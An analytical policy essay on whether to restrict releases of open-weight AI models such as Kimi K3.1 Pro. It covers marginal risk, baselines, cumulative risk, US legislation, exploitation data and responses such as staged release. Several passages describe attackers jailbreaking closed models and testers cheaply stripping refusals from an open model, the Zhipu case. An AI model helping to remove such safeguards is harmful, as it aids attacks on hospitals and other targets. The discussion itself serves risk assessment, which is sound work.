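Further training can quickly raise a model's test scores. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. On Moonshot's own exploit test, that training raised the score from 33.3% to 81% in about three months, or to 90.5% without the filter. Moonshot hasn't said what this cost, and few attackers could match its staff or computing power. But K3's weights are public, so anyone with similar resources could start from the same model. An official who had cleared K3 in July because it solved only a third of the tasks would have been assuming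 that nobody else could make the same improvement.

A tester can allow for some of this by spending more than today's attackers could. Suppose the cost of producing a given improvement falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, the rate at which Moonshot says its training became more efficient between Kimi K2 and K3. An attack that costs $1 million now would cost $400,000 in a year and $100,000 in about two and a half years. If an attacker can afford $100,000, a model that withstands a $1 million test should be safe from that attacker for roughly two and a half years. The real rate for fine-tuning may be quite different, and a new method could suddenly make an attack cheap, so the official should treat this estimate as a reason to test again rather than a guarantee.

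Officials can also check their estimate a few months after release by running the original test on the most popular modified versions of the model. If any scored well above the testers' worst case, the testers' budget was too small or they missed a method. Officials couldn't withdraw the model by then, but they could warn hospitals and use a larger budget to test the developer's next model.

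## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

An official who has found a model dangerous still has to ask how much risk its release would add. This marginal risk is the risk with the release minus the risk without it. Suppose the ransomware gang in the hospital example would have a 20% chance of closing a dozen hospitals next year if a model's weights were public, and a 14% chance if they were not. The marginal risk would be 6 percentage points. Testing the model helps estimate the 20%, but the 14% depends on the baseline, which is whatever the gang would use instead. People often disagree about the baseline even when they agree about the model.

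### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divide the estimate into six steps, which they adapted from the way security engineers analyse threats. For the hospital gang, the steps would look like this:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attacker is, what resources they have and how they would do the harm. Here five criminals need working exploits within a week.
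2. Establish the existing risk without open-weight models, such as how often gangs close hospitals now.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as security updates, offline backups and police work.
4. Gather evidence of the marginal risk by comparing what the gang could do against those defences with the model and without it.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond. Hospitals might use the same model to find their own flaws, or start installing updates within three days.
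6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example that the gang won't recruit a skilled programmer.

Kapoor and colleagues usually take the present world as the baseline, but they also allow others, such as releasing the model only through the developer's own service. They warn against assuming that such a service is safe, since people bypass its safeguards too.

They then checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against the steps. Only the study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material covered every step. The studies of phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons did not adequately cover the fourth.

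In their biology study, Gopal and colleagues argued that untrained people could use open models to obtain pandemic pathogens. They didn't examine how such a person might proceed without a model, compare the model's answers with information on the internet, or ask whether a closed model would help as much once someone had bypassed its safeguards. In their cyber study, Seger and colleagues described malware in broad terms and didn't clearly identify an attacker. Musser's disinformation study showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it left out the cost of spreading it through fake accounts, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably larger.

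These gaps don't show that the risks are small. Kapoor and colleagues say only that the studies can't demonstrate an added risk by themselves, and the studies can't rule one out either. Several of them worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but their criticism is easy to check against the studies and seems fair.

They reached opposite conclusions in their own two worked examples. They found considerable marginal risk from sexual images made of people without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but fine-tuned open image models let non-experts make them of specific people, and users had already made vast numbers. They found low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and the team knew of no criminals who had succeeded with open models.

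The cyber result is out of date. It dates from when an open model such as Llama 2 could point out a flaw in a few lines of code, and it assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Kimi K3.1 Pro can write exploits and take over a small simulated company. The six steps still work, but someone has to repeat them for each generation of models.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro against four baselines

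Suppose the gang would have a 20% chance of success next year with K3.1 Pro's weights public, closing the hospitals would cost society $1 billion, and holding the model back would cost $50 million. The figures in this table are invented, but they show how much the baseline can change the conclusion.

| What the gang would use without the release | Chance of success without the release | Marginal risk | Expected added harm | Verdict |
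|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks | 4% | 16 points | $160 million | Hold back |
| A closed model with working safeguards | 6% | 14 points | $140 million | Hold back |
| A closed model as jailbroken | 14% | 6 points | $60 million | Hold back, narrowly |
| An open-weight model already released | 19% | 1 point | $10 million | Release |

The release makes the attack five times as likely as it would be with search engines, but only about 5% more likely than it would be with existing open-weight models. A critic of the release could accurately cite the first figure, and a supporter could accurately cite the second.

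Search engines and textbooks are a sensible baseline for assessing the information a model provides. The laboratory and planning trials in biology mostly used the internet alone as their baseline, so they measure what models add to internet access, not what one more open-weight model adds when several are already available. For cyberattacks, this baseline is now of little use because search engines and textbooks cannot carry out a 23-step attack.

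A comparison with a safeguarded closed model assumes that the safeguards work. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards when it compared the model with K3.1 Pro, so its results don't show how much a gang could do with Mythos 5 when the safeguards are on.

The jailbroken baseline assumes that attackers can get around the safeguards, and some clearly do. The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that attackers had used its closed model for reconnaissance, exploitation and data theft. Biasini's *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (2026) analyses prompts that the security company Cisco Talos collected from attackers' computers, which were running tools such as Claude Code and Gemini.

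But a jailbroken model may not stay available. If its developer notices the gang after two months and blocks its access, the gang has to find another way in or do without the model for the other ten months. The gang could use K3.1 Pro all year. Comparing the models only on release day therefore understates what the open-weight model adds.

The case for withholding K3.1 Pro is weakest when the baseline is existing open-weight models. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash did slightly better than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's exploit test. If that result is right, the release gives the gang little extra help with the skill it lacks. It might still give extra help with attacks on whole networks, which the test doesn't cover.

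The right baseline is what the particular attacker would do if the weights stayed private. For the gang, that is probably using another open-weight model, which is free to download and doesn't require an account that a provider could close. A foreign intelligence service might rely on its own staff. An amateur who can't set up a large model might go back to a search engine, but might also be unable to use K3.1 Pro. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with earlier open models was therefore reasonable for attackers who could run those models.

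*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, compares a release with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one level with them would get standard evaluations, and one well below them would get a simplified check.

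Those tiers are easy to apply, but they don't measure marginal risk unless attackers can use the best closed models. K3.1 Pro fell far short of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range, so it might count as well below the frontier and get a light check, even though it matches Mythos 5. The framework's worst-case tests and lower danger thresholds for all frontier open-weight releases partly make up for this.

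Officials can recognize a wrong baseline by what attackers do after the decision. If officials clear a model because an equivalent one is already available, and attackers then switch to the new one, the two weren't equivalent. If officials block a model's release and the same attacks happen with other tools, they overestimated what the release would have added.

### The argument that attackers already have it

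The usual argument against restricting a release is that attackers can already get the same information or an equally good model, so a restriction would burden legitimate users and protect nobody. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning when people can already get the abilities cheaply and easily elsewhere. They also observe that most evaluations don't systematically compare a model with the alternatives, so developers often assert that a release adds little risk without measuring it.

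Where two models really are equal for the attacker's purpose, the argument is correct. Blocking the second one achieves nothing.

Two models that score the same on a benchmark with a fixed number of attempts may still pose different risks if one is cheaper to run. Suppose each has a 1% chance of breaking into a hospital's network on each attempt, but an attempt costs $100 with the older model and $10 with the newer one. A gang with $1,000 can make 10 attempts with the older model, which gives it about a 10% chance of at least one success, or 100 attempts with the newer model, which raises the chance to about 63%.

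Convenience has a similar effect. Photoshop was available for years before open image models, but the models greatly increased the number of people who could make a convincing fake. Public written information can also be hard to use, because a novice has to find the right paper, understand it and notice what it leaves out. This may partly explain why novices in Zhang's study did better with models than with the internet alone.

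The best reply is to compare the alternatives more carefully. Testers can give each option the same budget, deadline and operator, then count successes. If the new model still adds almost nothing, its convenience doesn't matter much. This reply addresses a single release, but not a long series of them.

### Five releases that each add 20%

Suppose an official approves any release that adds less than 25% to the existing risk, and that the risk in January is 100 on some agreed scale. Five developers publish models during the year, and each release adds 20% to the risk at that moment. The total goes from 100 to 120, 144, 173, 207 and finally 249:

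100 × 1.2^5 ≈ 249

The official has followed the rule every time, and the risk has risen by 149%. A single release with that effect would have failed by a wide margin. The total rise is more than the 100% sum of five 20% increases because each increase applies to a total that the earlier releases have already raised.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers deal with this kind of accumulation by periodically reviewing whether the trend in capabilities calls for a different release threshold. This is sensible but leaves open how much accumulated risk is too much.

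Each release also makes the next one easier to justify. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open models of mid-2025, and a year later Thinking Machines compared Inkling with the open models then available. Both comparisons may have been accurate, but the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone else, because a reckless release becomes part of the next developer's baseline. A developer could also exploit the rule deliberately by publishing five modest upgrades instead of one large one that would have failed.

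A fixed baseline date would prevent this. The official would compare every new model, by itself, with the tools available on 1 January. If the five models each improve on the last at writing exploits, the first passes at 20% above the January level, but the second fails at 44% above it.

Risk can still accumulate when the baseline date is fixed. Suppose each of the five models adds a different danger, such as writing exploits or imitating voices on the telephone. Each model alone raises risk only 20% above the January level, so all five pass and the total still reaches 249. A cap on total risk would prevent this. With a cap of 150, the official could approve the first two releases, which bring the total to 144, but not the third.

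Both rules can penalise American developers for releases they had nothing to do with. If foreign developers publish four of the five models and the official can't stop them, the risk rises anyway. A sixth model that only equals the others would then add nothing, yet under the fixed baseline it would still count as far more dangerous than anything available in January. The cap would block any further release that added even slightly to the risk. A cap also favours whoever publishes first, and it depends on measuring total risk, which nobody can yet do well.

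Defenders may also reduce the risk between releases. If hospitals improved enough to cut the risk by 15% after each release, every cycle would multiply it by 1.2 × 0.85, or 1.02. After five releases, the risk would be only about 10% higher than in January. Kapoor and colleagues include such improvements in their fifth step, and open-weight models may help because hospitals can run them too. But the official should check that hospitals have improved before approving the next release on that basis.

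Keeping both a current and a fixed baseline makes sense because they inform different decisions. The current baseline shows whether withholding this particular model would protect anyone, while the fixed one shows how much the danger has grown and therefore whether hospitals need more help, whether or not the model is released. Officials could also exclude a developer's own earlier models from the current baseline, which would stop a company from splitting one large release into several small ones.

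### Public information in the FRONTIER Act and SB 53

Two American texts already restrict the use of other AI models as a baseline. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It excludes risk from information that is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form", but only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". *California SB 53* (2025) has the same exclusion and condition. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the exclusion among the amendments to the original bill.

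A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's model, to show that information was already available. Suppose a new model explains how to overcome a certain problem in making a toxin. If a published handbook explains it in much the same way, the explanation doesn't count as a catastrophic risk. If the only other source is an open-weight model from last year, the exclusion doesn't apply. For information, this rule has nearly the same effect as a fixed baseline from before foundation models existed, so successive developers can't each justify a release by citing the previous one.

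The phrase "substantially similar form" also partly addresses the objection about convenience. Facts scattered over thirty scientific papers are public, but a developer would struggle to argue that they resemble a single set of instructions that the model has adapted to the user's equipment. The drafters didn't specify how similar the form must be, so courts or regulators would have to decide.

The condition has a loophole. If someone posts a model's answer on an ordinary website, a later developer could cite that website as a source other than a foundation model. The condition's purpose suggests that such a source shouldn't count, but its wording doesn't clearly exclude it, and investigators may not be able to tell whether a person or a model wrote the page.

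The FRONTIER Act has a further gap that SB 53 avoids. Before the exclusion applies, the bill requires that a model's help with a weapon be "assistance that is not publicly available". The phrase doesn't specify a source, so a developer could argue that anything a person can get from a downloadable model is publicly available, and that its own model therefore poses no catastrophic risk of that kind. SB 53 instead refers to "expert-level assistance", as an analysis by the California State Assembly confirms, and that standard doesn't depend on whether another model offers the same help.

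A court might reject the developer's argument because accepting it would leave the condition about foundation models with little effect in weapons cases. Congress could settle the matter by repeating the condition in the earlier phrase.

The exclusion matters less for cyberattacks because it covers information, and a model that breaks into a network does more than supply it. Both texts also count a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, regardless of what information was available elsewhere.

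The strict baseline is easier to defend because neither text forbids a release just because it poses a catastrophic risk. A developer whose model only matches its rivals has to assess and report a risk that the model may barely increase, which takes some staff time. If a later law used the same definition to block releases, it would sometimes block a model when doing so protected nobody. A law that restricts releases should therefore take rival models into account, although a reporting law can reasonably ignore them.

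### Evidence from real attacks

Estimates of marginal risk would be better if investigators could compare them with actual attacks. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 289 reported cyberattacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or credibly seem to have done so. The share of cases in which AI reportedly did some of the attack work itself rose from 13 of 80 in 2025 to 79 of 177 in 2026 (up to 17 November).

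Only 119 of the 289 entries name the model. Closed models are also more likely to appear in such a list, because their developers can see and report misuse. We would therefore expect many reports about Claude and few about open-weight models even if attackers used both equally.

At least one documented attack has used an open-weight language model. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware called LameHug, which used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to write the commands it ran on infected computers. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's online service. The case proves misuse, but it suggests very little marginal risk, because the commands did routine jobs such as copying documents and a programmer could have written them in advance.

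The broadest figures concern software flaws. *Antallet sårbarheter har eksplodert* (Jørgenrud, 2026) reports that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had reached 100,000 by late November, more than double the previous year's. But the security company VulnCheck found no matching jump in the flaws that attackers exploit. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) puts newly exploited flaws at 1.4% of newly recorded ones in the first half of the year, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The technology site Clubic reported in November that VulnCheck still put the share near 1.4%.

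Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), no higher a rate than for other flaws. Across all flaws, attackers exploited about 200 within a month of publication, much as in earlier periods. Garrity concludes that the effect of AI has so far been "real but modest". These figures are decent evidence against the fear that every new flaw quickly leads to a new attack.

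A steady share of exploited flaws is weak evidence that the danger hasn't grown, because the number exploited still rises if the total number of flaws does. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2025. If the share for 2026 is 1.4% of 100,000 flaws, the list would gain 1,400, or 58% more than in 2025.

The share of recorded flaws known to be exploited can also fall for reasons unrelated to attackers. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not calculate this share because more organisations can now file records, which raises only the number of recorded flaws. Garrity also warns that attackers often use a flaw months or years after publication, so many from 2026 may still join the list of exploited flaws.

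Counts of newly exploited flaws vary by source. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google's threat researchers counted an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026, a rise of 71%. VulnCheck's count rose by only 10% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The periods and methods differ, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but an official could support quite different conclusions by quoting only one.

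The number of flaws known to be exploited depends on who is monitoring for attacks. In November, VulnCheck put deliberately vulnerable copies of OpenEMR, a free medical records system, on the internet. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports more than 1,000 attacks on them in 23 days, through eight flaws. Attackers began using five of the flaws within a day of their formal registration. None of the eight was in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. For hospitals that install updates after two weeks, the speed of these attacks outweighs the reassurance of the low overall share of flaws exploited.

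A count of flaws doesn't measure the harm attackers did either. One flaw might let a gang into a single clinic while another lets it shut down a dozen hospitals, but each counts once. None of these totals records whether the attackers used AI, let alone an open-weight model.

Timing limits the evidence as well. Garrity's figures end in June, before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, and K3.1 Pro's weights have been public only since November. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote at the end of October that the cyber risks of AI had begun to materialise that month with a wave of critical flaws, and took the strain on security teams as a sign that defenders were responding. The counts cannot yet show whether open-weight models contributed much to the wave.

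The absence of biological attacks is even weaker evidence that a release was harmless, because such attacks are so rare. Suppose a release doubled the chance of an attack from 1% a year to 2%. The chance of seeing no attack in the next three years would fall only from 97% to 94%, so three years without an attack would do little to distinguish a harmless release from one that had doubled the risk.

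Investigators could make the cyber evidence much more useful by recording which models they find on attackers' computers, whether the attackers had modified them, and what the attackers had used before. A few dozen such records would show what attackers switch to when a new model comes out, which would help officials choose a baseline more than another year of flaw counts would.

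## Choosing a response and weighing its costs

An official who knows roughly how much danger a release would add still has to decide what to do about it. Forbidding the release is one option, but it usually has the greatest downsides. NTIA set out a method for choosing a response in its July 2024 report on open weights, and most of that method is still usable.

### The procedure NTIA proposed

NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter describes a three-step procedure. Officials first collect evidence about what models can do and about the harms and benefits of publishing their weights. They then compare this evidence with thresholds they have set in advance. If the evidence passes a threshold and the added risk substantially outweighs the added benefit, they consider acting.

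For each risk, officials would keep a set of leading indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a list of possible responses. A leading indicator is a sign of what open-weight models will be able to do but can't yet. The most important one was what the best closed models could do. Others included AI agents' ability to act on the world outside the model, the number of people using a system, and the availability of physical materials an attacker would need. NTIA also wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", its name for the capability lag.

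For the ransomware gang in the hospital example, the indicators might be how many of the 40 flaws the best closed model can exploit and how many days hospitals take to install updates. If a closed model could exploit 8 flaws, the government would warn hospitals. If an unreleased open-weight model could exploit 4, the government would ask for its release to be delayed.

In 2024, NTIA advised against restricting open weights because it didn't have enough evidence that they added much risk, but it didn't rule out future restrictions. A ban would have cut off some of the research that could supply the missing evidence. NTIA also admitted that the government couldn't yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them, so its main advice was to build that capacity. The loss of research is a good argument against banning open weights in general, but a weaker one against holding back a single model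 above a threshold, because researchers could still study the others.

No agency seems to have published the thresholds NTIA called for. The NSA's classified threshold comes closest, but it covers only cyber abilities and belongs to a framework that reportedly excludes open-weight models. AISI now measures the lag, so officials have at least one of the indicators. They still have not agreed on how short the lag must get, or what else must happen, before they should act.

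### Responses from lightest to heaviest

Monitoring means testing models as they appear and recording which ones attackers use. It can start once a model passes the first filter, without a finding that the model is dangerous. One example is the assessment that UK AISI and CAISI published a week after Kimi K3's launch. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, another chapter of the 2024 report, lists costs including specialist staff across many agencies and reporting duties that small companies may struggle to afford. Monitoring can also spend public money without reducing the risk much if nobody acts on the results.

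A warning to defenders makes sense as soon as a closed model shows a dangerous skill. After two OpenAI models completed AISI's hardest cyber range, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded on 1 December 2026 with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the centre wants organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours. Defenders bear most of the burden, and false alarms may lead them to ignore later warnings. Warnings are less useful against biological weapons, because human bodies can't be updated like software. NTIA suggested restricting materials instead for dangers that depend on physical ingredients.

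In a staged release, the developer first offers the model as a service and publishes the weights later. This suits a model that has passed a threshold if a few months' delay would give defenders time to prepare. Moonshot voluntarily staged its release of Kimi K3 for a brief period, launching the model as a service 11 days before its deadline for publishing the weights. If officials extended this period to four months, the developer could still earn money and block abusive accounts, but users who need a private copy would have to wait.

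One public comment that NTIA cites would allow developers to publish a model's weights only if no substantial harm had emerged during the hosted period. This condition provides limited reassurance because the hosted model still has its safeguards, which attackers will remove after the weights are published. The hosted period is better used for worst-case tests and preparing defenders.

Officials could also require the developer to change the model. This would be justified if they found that the danger depends on knowledge the developer can remove without ruining the rest of the model. The filtering results described earlier suggest this is more likely in biology than in hacking. But filtering is applied to training data, so a developer that receives the order after training may have to train the model again. Legitimate biologists would also lose a useful assistant.

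Requiring companies to disclose that they use a model and limiting government purchases do little about a dangerous capability, because criminals such as ransomware gangs won't comply with disclosure rules and don't sell to the government. These measures make sense when officials find that the country relies too heavily on a foreign supplier. Disclosure adds some paperwork for companies and may lose them some customers, while a purchase ban may force agencies and contractors to pay more for a substitute.

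The most restrictive response is to ban release. NTIA distinguished a complete ban on distributing a model from a ban on publishing its weights that still allows hosted access. The second gives most of the protection with much smaller drawbacks, because the developer keeps control of the model and people can still use it. Justifying either ban requires strong evidence that the release would add a large danger that defenders couldn't reduce in time. The government would also need the legal power to impose it.

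### Comparing each response with the next one

In the K3.1 Pro example, releasing the model added $60 million of expected harm if the gang would otherwise have used a jailbroken closed model, and holding it back cost $50 million. Barring the release was therefore slightly better than doing nothing, but an official has other options. The table gives invented figures for two of them.

| Response | Cost | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
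|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Warn hospitals | $5 million | $24 million | $19 million |
| Warn hospitals and delay the weights by four months | $20 million | $42 million | $22 million |
| Bar the release | $50 million | $60 million | $10 million |

Adding the delay to the warning costs another $15 million and prevents another $18 million of harm, so it is worth doing. Going from the delay to a bar costs a further $30 million and prevents only another $18 million of harm. The official should stop at the delay, although a bar would have seemed worthwhile if compared only with doing nothing.

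Heavier responses become worthwhile when the harm is larger. If closing the hospitals cost society $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the bar would have a net benefit of $550 million and the delay $400 million. A bar may also be the best choice when preparation wouldn't help, which is more likely with a new pathogen than with flaws in hospital software.

### Using the capability lag to prepare

AISI describes the lag as advance notice of when abilities will become available without the protections closed developers can apply. If a closed model released on 1 December 2026 shows a dangerous skill, a lag of 4 to 7 months means an open-weight model would have the same skill between 1 April and 1 July 2027. Defenders should finish preparing by 1 April, because planning for the middle of the range could leave them exposed for about six weeks.

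Suppose hospitals need 6 weeks to list their vulnerable machines, 8 weeks to buy and test a faster way of updating them, and 4 weeks to train staff. To finish these 18 weeks of work by 1 April, they would have to start by 26 November, five days before the closed model came out. If testers take three weeks to discover and report the skill, the hospitals would start on 22 December and finish on 27 April.

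This calculation also shows how long a delay to request. A developer with an open-weight model ready on 1 April should delay its release by nearly four weeks, while one with a model ready in July needn't delay at all. Without a preparation plan, a delay would mostly postpone the attacks.

Real warnings can take longer than three weeks to arrive. At about the time of the NCSC's warning, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had completed the Zero Energy range, but OpenAI had announced the model in September. The lag runs from the closed model's release, so two or three months of it had already passed. An organisation that first learned of the danger from the NCSC had about one to five months left.

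The NCSC forecasts that open-weight models will probably catch up with today's best closed ones in 2027, a forecast Martin takes from AISI's December results. The forecast doesn't give a month, so a hospital that treated December 2027 as its deadline could be 11 months late if the models catch up in January.

AI can help defenders find their weaknesses faster, but repairs may still take as long as before. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a pilot in which British departments used frontier models to look for flaws. The findings still had to go through the usual process for reviewing and fixing software. Hospitals should therefore plan around when the last repair will be finished, not when the search ends. They also need money. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment.

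Some skills, such as codebreaking, allow even less delay. In early December, US agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use, and Anthropic announced a block on codebreaking with Claude for all customers. Nobody could impose such a block on every copy of an open-weight model. Network operators therefore have to replace the vulnerable encryption before an open-weight model acquires the skill, however long the replacement takes.

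The estimated lag between closed models and comparable open-weight models comes only from cyber tests, so it is weak evidence about biology. The lag has also shrunk since 2025. If open-weight models began arriving earlier than the estimated range, officials would need to start basing warnings on closed models still in development.

### The benefits that restrictions would remove

Research would suffer because many experiments require access to the weights. According to one comment to NTIA, researchers used the weights of Mistral 7B, a small French model, to cut the computation needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten. Banning the open release of a few very capable models would leave most such work unaffected, but it would keep outside researchers from studying the models whose dangers they most need to understand, unless the developer gave them supervised access.

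Companies also value privacy. The news and information company Thomson Reuters runs a heavily retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen entirely within its own infrastructure, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Airbnb runs Chinese models through American service providers. Both arrangements keep customers' data away from the models' developers.

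Open-weight models also put downward pressure on prices. In AISI's cyber tests, for example, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost far less to run than Anthropic's closed models. Cheap models let small companies compete with larger ones. Fewer open-weight models would therefore raise costs for many businesses that have nothing to do with security.

For most countries, national independence may be the biggest benefit of open-weight models. Hedlin cites a count that attributes 59 of the significant AI models developed in 2025 to the United States, 35 to China, and one each to France and Britain. Nearly every other government has to rent a foreign model or run a copy of one. Renting proved risky in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. A British hospital that depended on Mythos would have lost access overnight, while a downloaded model would have kept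 working.

Defenders can use open-weight models too. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. A hospital might prefer to search its own systems with a model it runs privately rather than show an outside company where it is vulnerable. But hospitals can also use closed models, and the best of these are better at finding flaws. Open-weight models therefore help defenders most when they can't afford closed models or can't share their data.

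### Whether American limits would help China

After Kimi K3's release, the White House and Congress considered several proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. The main strategic objection is that users would turn to Chinese models instead. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that universities, start-ups and most governments will build on open models because they can't build their own. Without American models, they would adapt Chinese ones, giving China lasting influence over technical standards.

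There is good evidence that Chinese models are already popular. They account for 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, and developers have made more than 200,000 versions of Qwen. In October, the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that tracks usage, were all Chinese. But Just Security acknowledges that downloads don't translate directly into revenue or use in products.

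Hedlin adds that American laboratories may be better placed to develop safeguards that users can't easily remove, and that they could spread these safeguards through open-weight releases. A country with capable open-weight models would also have more credibility when proposing joint safety standards to China. The first argument depends on research that hasn't yet succeeded, since attackers can still remove every known safeguard with enough effort.

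Supporters of restrictions can reasonably reply that users have moved to Chinese models while American developers were free to publish theirs, so the shift has other causes, mainly price and performance. A narrow restriction might add little to that shift. Airbnb uses Qwen to answer guests and summarise support calls, and neither job requires a model that can break into a hospital's computer systems. If a threshold held back only the few American models with that ability, most businesses would still have American models to choose from.

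The reply is weaker for programming, because the skills that make a model good at repairing software also help it exploit flaws. A threshold on hacking ability could hold back the American models that would compete best with Kimi. Officials still have to weigh that loss of commercial influence against the attacks the restriction is meant to prevent. They can't assume that losing market share is always worse, because a gang could use a model to shut down hospitals.

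The objection to barring an American model's release is strongest when an equally capable Chinese model is already public, because the bar would then protect almost nobody and lose customers. It is weakest when the American model is well ahead, because barring it would allow time to prepare before anyone else published an equivalent.

The government could also make American models more attractive without loosening any threshold. Hedlin proposes that it promise to pay laboratories that deliver open-weight models meeting set standards for performance and safety, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. In September, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Such support is a sensible answer to competition from China, but it also pays for more models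 that nobody can recall once they are released, so the safety standards would have to include worst-case tests.

### Depending on a Chinese model and being attacked with one

Washington has so far treated Chinese open-weight models mainly as a commercial dependence. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee released a joint report by their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. The chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which spread through American telephone networks because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove and replace Chinese network equipment.

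The investigation examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb's Qwen-based assistant handles about 80,000 conversations a day, and DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built one of its main models on Kimi, but the public learned this only when an outside developer identified it.

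The chairmen worry that dependence on Chinese models will become expensive. Chinese developers have begun requiring separate agreements from some large commercial users, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Some Chinese models may also have hidden faults. Researchers found that a few wrote less secure code when requests mentioned politically sensitive topics.

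The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to another model almost immediately. China can't switch off weights that an American company has already downloaded, although it can withhold the next version. However, an old Huawei radio is easier to find than a renamed model inside another company's software.

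The chairmen also describe the risk that attackers will use the models. Several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions suffered break-ins in late September and early October. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The chairmen cite an American developer's finding that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Bot Mutiny reports that testers spent an estimated $4,400 to reduce the Zhipu model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

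One way to separate the risk of dependence from the risk of attack is to ask whether the concern would remain if the model were American. Most of the concern about dependence would disappear, but the danger to banks would remain because an attacker can download an American model just as easily. A weak Chinese model could still create a troublesome dependence, and a dangerous one could threaten American hospitals even if no American company used it.

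The measures now under discussion mostly address dependence. The chairmen's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, a record of which AI models each product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen also asked President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use those developers' models (The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*). They also recommended systematic testing of Chinese models, which would help with both risks.

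The purchase ban has a precedent in the No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill from June 2025. According to MeriTalk, the bill would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to foreign adversaries without prior approval. A ban is fairly easy to justify for sensitive government systems, where a hidden fault could do great damage and the government can choose its suppliers. Extending it to all contract work would be more burdensome, because a small contractor may not know which model its coding tool contains. In September, Reuters reported that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

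The Treasury and the White House science office have also considered a milder measure, which would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters' sources described the plan as a way to discourage reliance on the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. AsiaOne reported that it wasn't clear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule. Officials had threatened sanctions over the alleged copying of American models but had not restricted the Chinese developers.

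Disclosure would cost little and would show Congress and the agencies how widely American companies use these models, which neither now knows. To be useful, a disclosure would need to include the model's name and version, the job it does, and how long the company would need to replace it, because knowing only that a company uses "Chinese AI" would reveal little about the risk. Officials could then concentrate on the few uses that would be hard to change, such as a model embedded in a power company's control software, and leave alone those that are easy to change, such as restaurant chatbots.

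## Whether a restriction can be enforced

To bar or delay a release, an official needs a legal power and someone against whom it can be enforced. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to take two closed models off the market. Export controls are much weaker against open-weight models because the rules generally stop applying to software once it is public.

### Export control and published weights

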